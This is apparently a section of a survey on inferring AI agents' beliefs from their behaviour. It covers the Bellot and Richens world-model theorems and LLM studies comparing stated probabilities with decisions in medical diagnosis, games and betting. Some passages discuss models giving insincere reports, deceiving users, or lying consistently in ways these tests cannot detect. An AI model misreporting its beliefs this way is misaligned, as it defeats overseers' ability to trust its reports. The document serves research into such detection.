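Here $v$ stands for the values of all the variables, $P$ for the real probabilities and $\hat P$ for the AI's. The assumption is reasonable for an AI that has learned by trial and error in that environment. It rules out false beliefs about what the AI's actions do there, but not about what they would do elsewhere.

### The two world models

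The AI in the main example gives patients one of two treatments, 0 or 1, and its goal is a good outcome ($Y=1$). The outcome also depends on whether a patient's blood pressure is in band 0 or band 1 ($Z=0$ or $Z=1$), which the treatments don't affect. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a patient is:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
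|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer sees only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment:

| Blood pressure and outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Band 1, good outcome | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Band 1, bad outcome | 0.2 | 0 |
| Band 0, good outcome | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Band 0, bad outcome | 0.4 | 0.4 |

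Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI will prefer treatment 1. Among patients in band 1, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half. Among the others, each treatment works for a third.

Now suppose the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in band 1. This changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who were in band 1 already. But nobody has ever seen types 2, 3 and 5 in band 1, so the AI's world model has to fill in what would happen to them. Bellot and colleagues give two models that do so differently:

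| Patient type, with blood pressure forced into band 1 | First model, treatment 0 | First model, treatment 1 | Second model, treatment 0 | Second model, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models agree about each type at its usual blood pressure, so both give exactly the probabilities the observer saw. But for people on the second drug, an AI with the first model will choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second model will choose treatment 0.

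If the first model is true but the AI believes the second, the AI will expect treatment 0 to work for 80% of these patients, when it will work for only 20%. Training could not have corrected this false belief, nor could anyone have detected it from the AI's behaviour during training.

### How strong the AI's preference could be

Bellot and colleagues define the "preference gap" as how much better the AI expects one treatment to do than the other. To find its limits, we can separate the 60% of patients whose response in band 1 is unknown from the rest.

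Treatment 1 is sure to work for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. If it fails for everyone else, its success rate is 0.4, and if it works for everyone else, the rate is 1. Treatment 0 is sure to work only for type 4, so its success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. The smallest possible gaps are therefore

$$\min \Delta_{1>0} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \min \Delta_{0>1} = 0.2 - 1 = -0.8.$$

To rule out treatment 0, the observer would need the first number to be above zero, so that the AI would prefer treatment 1 whatever its world model. To rule out treatment 1, the second would have to be above zero. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. But the observer has learned that the AI's preference for treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, when it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. The second world model gives the lowest value in that range, −0.4, and the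 first gives 0.6.

The uncertainty arises because a hidden factor may affect both a patient's blood pressure and their response to treatment. If the AI's world model contained no such factor, the AI would expect people on the second drug to respond like those who were in band 1 anyway. It would therefore expect success rates of 50% and 100%, and choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption of this kind, which applies only after accounting for some other variable, narrows the range.

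### When an observer can rule out a choice

Their first theorem gives the general condition. When the AI knows nothing else about the patient and the outcome is either good or bad, the observer can exclude a decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Z{=}z, Y{=}1) \;>\; P_{d^*}(Z{=}z, Y{=}1) + 1 - P_{d^*}(Z{=}z),$$

where $z$ is the value that the intervention forces. The left side is the worst that $d$ could do, and the right side is the best that $d^*$ could do. If no decision passes this test, there are always two world models that fit the observations and lead to different choices.

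The test is easier to pass when the forced value was already common. Suppose a share $q$ of patients are normally in band 1, where treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Across all patients, treatment 1 has a success rate of at least $q$, and treatment 0 has a success rate of at most $0.5q + (1-q)$. The observer can rule out treatment 0 when $q$ is above two thirds, but in the example $q$ is only 0.4.

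This assumes that the observer has seen the results of both treatments. An AI that had settled on treatment 1 from the start would provide no data about treatment 0, so the method works only if the AI sometimes tries each treatment.

Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range if the AI is grounded in all of them. Suppose a new clinic will fix both blood pressure and diet, but only 30% of the original patients had both values, so the responses of the other 70% are unknown. If the observer has also watched the AI in a clinic that fixed only diet, and 70% of the patients there had the right blood pressure, the unknown share falls to 30%. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for predicting the effect of fixing both, data from a clinic that has already fixed one of them are at least as informative as the original data. The observer can also combine data from different clinics,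 for instance by taking the lower limit for one treatment from one clinic and the upper limit for the other treatment from a second clinic.

By contrast, if the AI learns that something has changed what determines blood pressure, but doesn't learn how, we can't rule out any choice. The AI might assume that every patient has moved to the other band. Nobody has seen a patient in that band, so the AI could expect each treatment to work for everyone or for no one, and the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

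Partial information about the change helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients and learns that 90% of them are in band 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients in that band, the paper's formula gives smallest gaps of about −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −1 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues note that this formula can overstate the uncertainty, and it does here, since a direct count of the patient types gives −0.89 instead of −1.

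### The AI's beliefs about fairness and harm

The same approach shows which of the AI's moral beliefs an observer could infer. Under the definition of fairness that Bellot and colleagues use, the AI considers a decision fair if it expects that the person affected would have done no better or worse as a member of another group, such as another sex or race.

Suppose a decision turns out well for 70% of the women it affects. The AI might believe that it would have turned out well for all of them if they had been men, or for none of them, so the difference it expects could be anything from +0.3 to −0.7. Whatever the percentage, the range has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

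Harm is different. A decision harms someone, by the definition in the paper, if they would have done better under a default decision. If $E_d$ and $E_0$ are the success rates of the decision and the default, the share of people whom the AI believes it harms must satisfy

$$\max\{0,\,E_0 - E_d\} \;\le\; \text{harm} \;\le\; \min\{E_0,\,1-E_d\}.$$

(The formula printed in the paper doesn't match its own definition. If two treatments both cured everyone, it would imply that choosing one over the other harmed everyone.)

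In the original medical example, suppose the AI gives treatment 0 when the default is treatment 1. Treatment 0 has a 40% success rate and treatment 1 has a 60% success rate, so the AI must believe that it harms between 20% and 60% of patients. Applying the formula to each blood-pressure band separately narrows the range to 20% to 40%.

Behaviour reveals more about harm because the AI can give different treatments to similar groups of patients, which shows how often each treatment works. But it cannot change a patient's sex or race to see what would have happened.

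### When the assumptions hold only roughly

A real AI's world model will contain some errors even about its training environment. Bellot and colleagues therefore also consider "approximate grounding", in which the AI's probabilities may differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so at most 10% of the probability is in the wrong place.

The AI's goal may also differ slightly from the one the observer measures. Suppose the AI counts at least 90% of officially good outcomes as good. It could then count treatment 1 as a success for as few as $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ of patients, and treatment 0 as a success for every patient. The smallest possible value of treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's is therefore $0.36 - 1 = -0.64$.

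| What the observer assumes about the AI | Smallest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Smallest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, with a known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximately grounded | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Grounded, with a goal that is only related to the known one | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounded, with a completely unknown goal | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by trying random sets of probabilities close to the real ones, which is likely to miss the extremes. Moving 10% of the probability in the least favourable way gives −0.6 and −0.9. The last row matches what happens with bets, where an observer who doesn't know what someone wants cannot infer what they believe.

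An AI might also treat two options as equally good when it expects only a small difference between them. The observer can then rule something out only if the smallest gap exceeds some margin, not just zero.

These limits cover every world model that fits the data, without giving any of them more weight. An observer with a prior, like the one in the food-truck experiments, could say which model the AI probably has. But the observations fit both medical models equally well, so they could never change the observer's prior odds between the two. The limits also assume unlimited data and a world without feedback loops, which excludes cases where, for example, a patient's diet and blood pressure affect each other.

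### Recovering a world model by setting the goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025), by the same three authors and David Abel, seems much more optimistic. It proves that an observer can recover a model of an agent's environment from the agent's choices alone, if the agent is good at achieving many different goals. The observer gives the agent goals and sees which action it takes first.

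Suppose a robot has to deal with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice between two ways to succeed:

- press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times; or
- press the blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The robot's first button press shows which result it is aiming for. The observer repeats the question with different values of $k$:

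| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

A robot that chooses well switches to red at $k=7$. The procedure subtracts a half from $k$ and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of $6.5/10 = 0.65$. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at $k=70$ and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every action in every situation gives a complete model of what the agent's actions do.

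The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. If $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may sometimes choose the less likely result, but only if that result is at least half as likely as the other. In the example, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.55 and 0.75. The general error bound is

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

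where $n$ is the number of steps in the goal. Each push counts as two steps, one for making it and one for the result, and the button press is one more. With 100 pushes and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for the sticky door is at most 0.048. With $\delta = 0.5$ it is at most 0.065, so long goals matter more than near-perfect performance. Rare events are harder. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, the error with 100 pushes and $\delta = 0.1$ could be as large as the probability itself.

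The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the current state fully, and that it can reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time and that the agent does not choose at random.

Goals also have to take more than one step. A robot that only ever has to open the door on its next move needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent always chooses the best action for such goals, its choices put no limits on those probabilities.

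They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, and all of them failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The procedure still worked well for the most experienced agents. With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error in their recovered probabilities was 0.034, compared with 0.157 for the least experienced agents.

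#### The real world or the agent's picture of it?

The main theorem is about the real environment. An agent that is wrong about the door will fail at some of the goals, so assuming that it succeeds means assuming that its world model is roughly right. The method would then be little help in finding false beliefs.

Richens and colleagues also describe a version that could find them. It assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own world model, even if that model is wrong. The same questions then recover the agent's model, with the same error bound. If the robot wrongly thinks the door opens on 40% of pushes, it will switch to red at $k=4$.

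This seems to happen in the experiment. Its agents planned perfectly with whatever world model they had learned. For the least experienced agents, the error stayed at 0.155 even with a goal depth of 600. Longer goals should make the procedure more precise, so most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own beliefs.

This second version is harder to test, because an observer can measure whether an agent succeeds, but not whether it acts consistently with a model that nobody else can see. The assumptions are still weaker than Savage's, which require an agent to rank all its options and not just pick one. An agent that plans badly may know more than its choices show. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem establishes only that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

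### Why the two results are compatible

The observer in the medical example watches an AI pursue one goal, while the robot's observer can set as many goals as needed. Setting more goals would not be enough to tell the two medical models apart. Suppose the observer asked the AI to choose between at most $k$ and more than $k$ good outcomes among 100 patients, for each treatment in each blood-pressure band. The answers would reveal every probability that the AI assigns to the results of its treatments, but the two models agree on all of these probabilities.

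The two models disagree only about what happens when someone forces blood pressure into band 1, which neither treatment does. If the AI could prescribe the second drug itself, the drug's effects would be results of its own actions, and we could find out which model it had by asking the right questions. But to be good at goals that involve prescribing it, the AI would need to have learned what the drug does, and it would then no longer have the gap in its knowledge that allowed for two models.

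Richens and colleagues also point out that when two variables change at the same moment, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other, because its actions have the same results either way. But it would need to know this to adapt when something else changes one of the variables. The researchers conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

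An observer who sees the AI respond to many changes in its environment can therefore learn more. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose well after each of a wide range of interventions. In almost all environments that meet certain conditions, such an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that matters to its goal. If the agent always makes the best possible choice, the model is exact.

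The medical example shows how this could work. Suppose the AI learns that a random share $q$ of its patients take the second drug, but not which ones. An AI with the second world model expects treatment 0 to work for a share $0.4(1-q) + 0.8q$ of patients and treatment 1 for $0.6(1-q) + 0.4q$. It will switch to treatment 0 once $q$ is above one third. From the switching point, the observer can work out that the AI expects treatment 0 to do better by 0.4 among people on the drug:

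$$\frac{0.2 \times (1-\tfrac13)}{\tfrac13} = 0.4.$$

An AI with the first model would never switch. So behaviour can reveal the difference only if the observer sees what the AI does when some patients take the drug. The limits that Bellot and colleagues derive apply to an observer who must predict the AI's choice before that happens.

### Extensions from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. A random agent has to meet a higher standard, with $\delta$ below one half, because a robot could toss a coin to decide which button to press. One of the two results always happens, so the robot would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best robot. If $\delta$ were one half, it would count as competent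 even though its choices revealed nothing about the door.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Many different sequences satisfy the original goal of at most seven openings in ten pushes, such as three openings followed by seven failures. In the new version, only two sequences satisfy each goal. The agent therefore has to be good at far fewer goals, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

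*World Models in Pieces* (2026) studies agents that are good at some things and bad at others. Where an agent's competence isn't guaranteed, the same policy can look just as successful under a different world model, so the policy alone doesn't identify the real one. The paper proposes certifying the recovered model piece by piece, concentrating on steps the agent has to get right, such as a bottleneck it must pass through to reach its goals. It warns that without some outside check, an observer may recover a model that explains the behaviour but is wrong about the world.

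A model that is wrong about the world may still accurately describe what an agent believes. Suppose a robot keeps choosing a route through a door that rarely opens. A model in which the door opens easily would explain this and might match the robot's beliefs. But the robot might also know that the door sticks and be bad at planning routes. Asking it to bet on how many times the door will open could help separate the two explanations, provided that it is better at choosing bets than at choosing routes.

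## Language-model agents whose beliefs are judged by their choices

Language models are convenient agents to study because a researcher can ask them what they believe. The researcher can also put the same case to a model in separate conversations, so that asking about its belief in one doesn't influence its choice in another. Several recent studies use these advantages to judge models' beliefs, mostly from what the models say and do.

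### A dungeon game with 36 kinds of character

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025, later revised), Starace and Soule had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems" taken from Dungeons & Dragons, which classes characters as good, neutral or evil, and as lawful, neutral or chaotic. These "belief systems" are moral outlooks, not beliefs about facts such as where a chocolate is. They are closer to desires, so the results bear only indirectly on false beliefs.

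Each character crosses a 10 by 10 grid of rooms to find the exit. Most rooms contain a moral test, such as an officer's offer of power in return for help with a corrupt scheme. Others contain an item to take or leave, such as a golden idol that is valuable but heavy. A character who wants wealth should take the idol, and one who wants speed should leave it. Before each move, the character asks a question about the room.

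The researchers scored how well each choice suited the character's assigned profile, and kept only games that scored at least 0.7 out of 1. Further filtering left 10,338 games with about 1.2 million steps. They trained two networks as observers. A recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, predicted the motivation. A transformer, which can compare steps that are far apart, predicted the outlook. Both received the text of the rooms, the actions and the character's questions.

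The observers identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time, but the outlook only 34.0% of the time, where guessing would give 11.1%. The table shows the accuracy for each outlook:

| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 35.9% | 23.2% | 41.6% |
| Neutral | 25.6% | 33.9% | 28.0% |
| Chaotic | 30.0% | 28.1% | 59.4% |

*Which Truths to Tell* (Starace, 2026), a dissertation that appears to use the same set of games, reports an accuracy of 49% overall and 60% to 72% for evil characters.

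Starace and Soule think evil characters are easier to identify because few other characters betray or exploit people. A character who helps a stranger may be kind, following a rule, or trying to keep good and evil in balance. The observer tended to answer "True Neutral" when it was unsure, and only 23% of those answers were right.

### Is the information missing, or did the classifier miss it?

If two outlooks lead to the same choices, no observer can use behaviour to tell them apart. Some results suggest that this is why the recurrent networks' accuracy was low. When the researchers raised the share of rooms with moral tests from 30% to 81%, the networks' accuracy rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. Adding the characters' questions didn't raise it further, and larger networks did no better than smaller ones.

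But the transformer then did better on the same games, so the type of network had caused part of the limit. Adjusting the transformer's size and learning rate raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 34.0%. It also had only about 800 training games for each outlook. Training it on a quarter, a half and all of them would show whether its accuracy was still rising with more data. Starace and Soule say their experiments can't show whether the missing information is absent from the behaviour or their classifiers failed to recover it.

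The researchers could find out more directly, because they have the agent itself. They could run Llama 3.1-8B with the prompt for each of the nine outlooks, record how probable each prompt makes the character's actual choices, and apply Bayes' rule. This would be inverse planning with the agent's real policy instead of an assumed one, and hardly any observer of those choices could do better. If this method also reached only 34%, the information would be missing from the choices.

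Even small differences between outlooks would add up over a game. Suppose that a Lawful Good character helps strangers 90% of the time and a Neutral Good one 80% of the time. If the character is Lawful Good, 75 independent choices will raise the log-odds of that outlook over the other by an average of

$$75\left[0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.8}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.2}\right]\approx 2.75,$$

which takes even odds to about 16 to 1. An average game has about 76 decisions. So if the outlooks differ by even this much, the ceiling belongs to the classifier.

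The accuracy might be lower in practice, because the researchers used the assigned profiles to discard games in which the model acted out of character, and an observer who doesn't know the profiles can't do that. The profiles also describe only what the prompt told the model to play. In one game, a Chaotic Evil character reported a warden's abuse of prisoners to the authorities and still scored 0.9 for staying in character. Llama's safety training may make its evil characters behave oddly, which would also make them easier to spot. Starace and Soule give reasons to doubt this explanation but don't rule it out.

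The observers also did badly when other language models played the characters. Accuracy for outlooks fell to 21.5% with Mistral-7B, 16.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 11.4% with Llama 3.3-70B, where the observer labelled 99% of games Lawful Good. Accuracy for motivations fell to around 60%. The larger Llama seemed to play its characters as faithfully as the smaller one, but its questions averaged 40 words instead of 14. The observers had probably learned the smaller Llama's style along with its characters' motives.

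### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

Asking a model for its belief directly creates another problem. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 10% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses heart disease. It may simply think that missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. If not, there are three other explanations:

- **Insincere report:** the model acts on a different belief from the one it states. It might be deceiving the user, or its training might have distorted the probabilities it gives.
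- **Noisy choice:** it states its belief correctly but chooses erratically.
- **No stable belief:** it produces a new answer for each prompt, with no lasting belief behind them.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, look for evidence of a mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions, without assuming how bad the model considers each error. They ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, using patients whose true condition is known. They then test two conditions.

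The first is sufficiency: the stated belief should contain all the information about the patient's condition that the model uses in its decision. Let $\theta$ be the true condition, $a$ the model's action and $p$ its stated probability. The condition is

$$a \perp \theta \mid p,$$

meaning that once we know $p$, learning $a$ tells us nothing more about $\theta$.

Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses disease in 40 of the 100. If the stated belief is sufficient, about 12 of those 40 will be ill, the same share as in the whole group. If 20 of them are ill, and only 10 of the other 60, the model knew something that it didn't report. Predicting illness from the stated probability alone gives a mean squared error of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Using the decision as well reduces it to

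$$0.4 \times \left(\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12\right) + 0.6 \times \left(\tfrac16 \times \tfrac56\right) \approx 0.183,$$

an improvement of about 13%.

The other condition is action guidance: the model's choices should shift systematically as its stated probability rises. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the model takes action $a$ when it states $p$, and let $d_a$ be how much more that action is worth to the model if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. For any $p$ lower than $p'$, the condition requires

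$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

The observer doesn't know the values $d_a$, so the test looks for the ones that best fit the data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here is a made-up example with three possible actions:

| Stated probability | Rules out disease | Defers | Diagnoses disease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.09 |
| Medium | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.46 |
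| High | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.83 |

The sums use values of 0 for ruling out disease, 0.43 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. They rise by 0.37 at each step. No other values give a larger minimum rise, so 0.37 is the model's margin. If there were only two actions and the model diagnosed disease in 20%, 60% and then 40% of patients as its stated probability rose, no values would make the sums rise at every step, and the margin would be negative.

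Yamin and colleagues prove that the data could have come from a near-rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs if and only if both conditions hold. "Near-rational" covers many kinds of imperfect chooser, including the noisily rational walker in the food-truck model. But the agent's preferences must depend only on its action and the patient's condition, not on other details of the case. Otherwise, any behaviour could be explained by supposing that the agent preferred whichever action it took in each case.

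### What the two tests can detect

The tests give different results for different kinds of mismatch:

| Made-up model | Sufficiency | Action guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports half the probability it believes | Passes | Passes |
| Reports its belief but sometimes acts at random | Passes | Passes, with a smaller margin |
| Believes either 0.2 or 0.4, reports 0.3 in both cases, and acts on its belief | Fails | Can pass |
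| Forms a somewhat different belief in each conversation | Fails | Can pass |
| Chooses its reports and its actions at random | Passes | Margin of about zero |

A consistent lie passes both tests because the true belief can still be worked out from the report. A model could report 90% whenever it believed 10%, and 10% whenever it believed 90%, and still pass, because the tests allow for an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out deliberate misreporting. A failure of sufficiency also can't distinguish a model that conceals information from one whose beliefs vary between conversations. The tests allow for noisy choices, so random errors in the decisions don't count against the stated beliefs.

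The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. Each model diagnosed structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children, with 200 cases per task. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test of sufficiency, but often little information was missing. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease.

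Most models did better on action guidance. The margin was clearly positive in nine combinations and clearly negative in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. In the other six, the data were consistent with a margin of zero, which could mean that the choices didn't depend on the stated probability.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If 40% of patients exercise, and a model gives exercisers a 10% chance of diabetes and others 20%, it should give 16% for a patient whose exercise habits it doesn't know. The models, including some that had done well on the other tests, often broke this rule by a wide margin. So a model's stated probabilities can be a good guide to its decisions even when they are inconsistent with each other.

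### One belief behind sixteen answers

A single stated probability may be a noisy measure of a stable belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore ask a model 16 questions about each case and look for one hidden number that explains all the answers. Three questions are about how likely something is, and 13 require a decision. There are 500 cases each of screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in games of Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

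Some of the decisions have the same probability threshold. A bet that gains 4 points if a patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 20%. The model should also recommend screening above 20% if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or if the prompt gives 20% as the threshold.

For each decision $j$, Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of saying yes depends on the hidden belief $z$:

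$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The two fitted numbers, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, distinguish a noisy model from one that uses the wrong threshold. Suppose a model's threshold for switching from no to yes is 20%, and it believes the probability is 30%. If $\beta_j = 2$, it answers yes 75% of the time. If $\beta_j = 0.5$, it answers yes 57% of the time, even though its threshold is the same.

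The researchers inferred $z$ from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The method also worked when they predicted a type of decision or a subject left out of the fitting. It worked much less well for weaker models. With the best models, asking for one probability gave over 90% of the predictive benefit of using all the other answers.

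Testing whether a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to others gives better evidence of a stable belief than comparing one report with one choice. A stable belief will still show across many answers even if the model chooses noisily, whereas without one, its answers to some questions won't help predict the rest.

This method is less good at detecting insincerity, because the scale of $z$ comes from the probabilities the model states. If a model halved every probability it stated, it would seem to use thresholds about half as high as those in its instructions, so its insincerity would look like a misapplied rule. But halving could not explain a threshold that changes with the wording of the decision. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. The strongest model used nearly the same threshold for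 all three forms.

#### Does the belief belong to the model or the conversation?

In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the model itself, to the model with a particular prompt, or to a whole conversation. To investigate, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers for the same case came from differences in the reasoning. Answers from one conversation helped predict decisions in another, but answers from the same conversation generally predicted them better.

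This complicates the medical tests, which elicited the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If a model's reasoning leads it to a probability of 20% in the first conversation and 40% in the second, its decision reflects a belief it was not asked to report. This may explain some of the information missing from the stated probabilities, even if the model stated them sincerely.

### When the stakes change the stated belief

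A model's beliefs shouldn't depend on what it stands to gain or lose. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, test this separately from whether a model acts on its beliefs. They ask the model for a probability five times without mentioning costs, and average the answers. In a new conversation, they add the costs and ask for both a probability and a decision.

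In one example, a model must decide whether to offer a student academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should intervene when the probability of dropping out is at least

$$\frac{100}{100+1000} \approx 0.091.$$

Suppose an agent first gives a probability of 5%. If it raises this to 30% after seeing the costs, and intervenes, its decision follows from its new belief, but the costs gave it no good reason to change that belief. If it gives 5% again and still intervenes, its belief is stable but its decision is wrong.

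Some shift is to be expected because the answers are partly random. If repeated answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both settings, the average difference will be about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{0.1^2 + \tfrac{0.1^2}{5}} \approx 0.087,$$

even if the stakes have no effect. The researchers measured this noise and counted only the shift beyond it.

The six models tested, small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, often shifted their beliefs when costs appeared and acted against the beliefs they had just stated. Fine-tuning substantially reduced both problems, and much of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar subjects and wordings. The training examples paired each model's own earlier probability with the decision it implied, so the models didn't have to learn new beliefs.

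However, because the probability and the decision come in the same answer, a model might select an action first and then generate a probability that justifies it. This would look like a change in belief, or like no error if the probability matched the earlier one. Fine-tuning also directly rewards agreement between a model's stated beliefs and its actions, which makes that agreement weaker evidence of sincerity.

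Bets can mislead an observer about an agent's beliefs if the observer ignores the odds. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI assistants predict all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup and bet up to \$100 of virtual money on each. All four considered the same result most likely in 92% of matches, but the correlation between confidence and bet size was 0.85 for Grok, just over 0.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and −0.20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

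Claude could have acted on its own beliefs despite the negative correlation. If it gives the favourite a 60% chance and a winning \$1 bet pays back \$1.60, its expected return is \$0.96, so the bet isn't worth making. If it gives a draw a 25% chance and a winning \$1 bet pays back \$4.50, its expected return is \$1.13, so betting on the less likely result is the coherent choice. Claude tended to bet more on unlikely results that it thought the market had undervalued, and lost 18% of what it staked. The loss suggests that its probabilities were worse than the market's on those bets. To judge whether Claude acted on its probabilities, an observer would have to use them to calculate the expected return of each bet.

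### Losing track in poker and The Chameleon

All of these decisions involve a single choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies how beliefs change during a game, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In its version of Kuhn poker, three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the players still in the game wins. In The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who didn't know the word. The paper also uses repeated games with two actions, in which the opponent is one of two types.

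The study asked the models for their beliefs about the hidden card, the chameleon's identity or the opponent's type. It also estimated beliefs from the models' activations, so it doesn't rely on behaviour alone. To measure coherence, it compared each change in belief, expressed in log-odds, with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 28% of the time and the other 63% of the time. Seeing A should multiply the odds of the second type by $0.63/0.28 = 2.25$, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.69. A model that moves only to 0.6 has changed its log-odds in the right direction, but by half the required amount. The coherence score is the correlation between actual and required changes, so a model that always moved half as far as it should could still score a perfect 1. The researchers therefore reported the size of the changes separately.

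Both kinds of belief became less coherent as the games went on, and the stated beliefs were less coherent at the start. The coherence score for beliefs read from activations fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Changes in belief also became too small, so the models reacted less and less to new evidence. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so chance variation in the models' answers can't explain the decline.

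However, the lower correlation may come partly from measuring beliefs in log-odds. When a belief is close to certainty, a small error in the probability changes the log-odds a lot. Moving from 0.50 to 0.51 changes them by 0.04, but moving from 0.97 to 0.98 changes them by 0.42. As evidence builds up in the repeated games, correct beliefs approach certainty, so the same small errors would lower the correlation more.

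The poker and Chameleon results are also harder to interpret because the required change depends on how the other players behave. In the repeated games, the prompt gives the probabilities for each type of opponent. In poker, the researchers calculated the probabilities by asking how the opposing language model would have bet with each possible card. A player that overestimated how often its opponent bluffs could update correctly on that assumption and still score badly, because the error would be in its world model rather than in how it uses evidence.

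When Sobotka and colleagues read a model's beliefs from its activations and wrote them into the prompt, its choices changed considerably, but it didn't consistently earn more. The researchers prompted the models to give only their action, so models that first reason in writing might play better.

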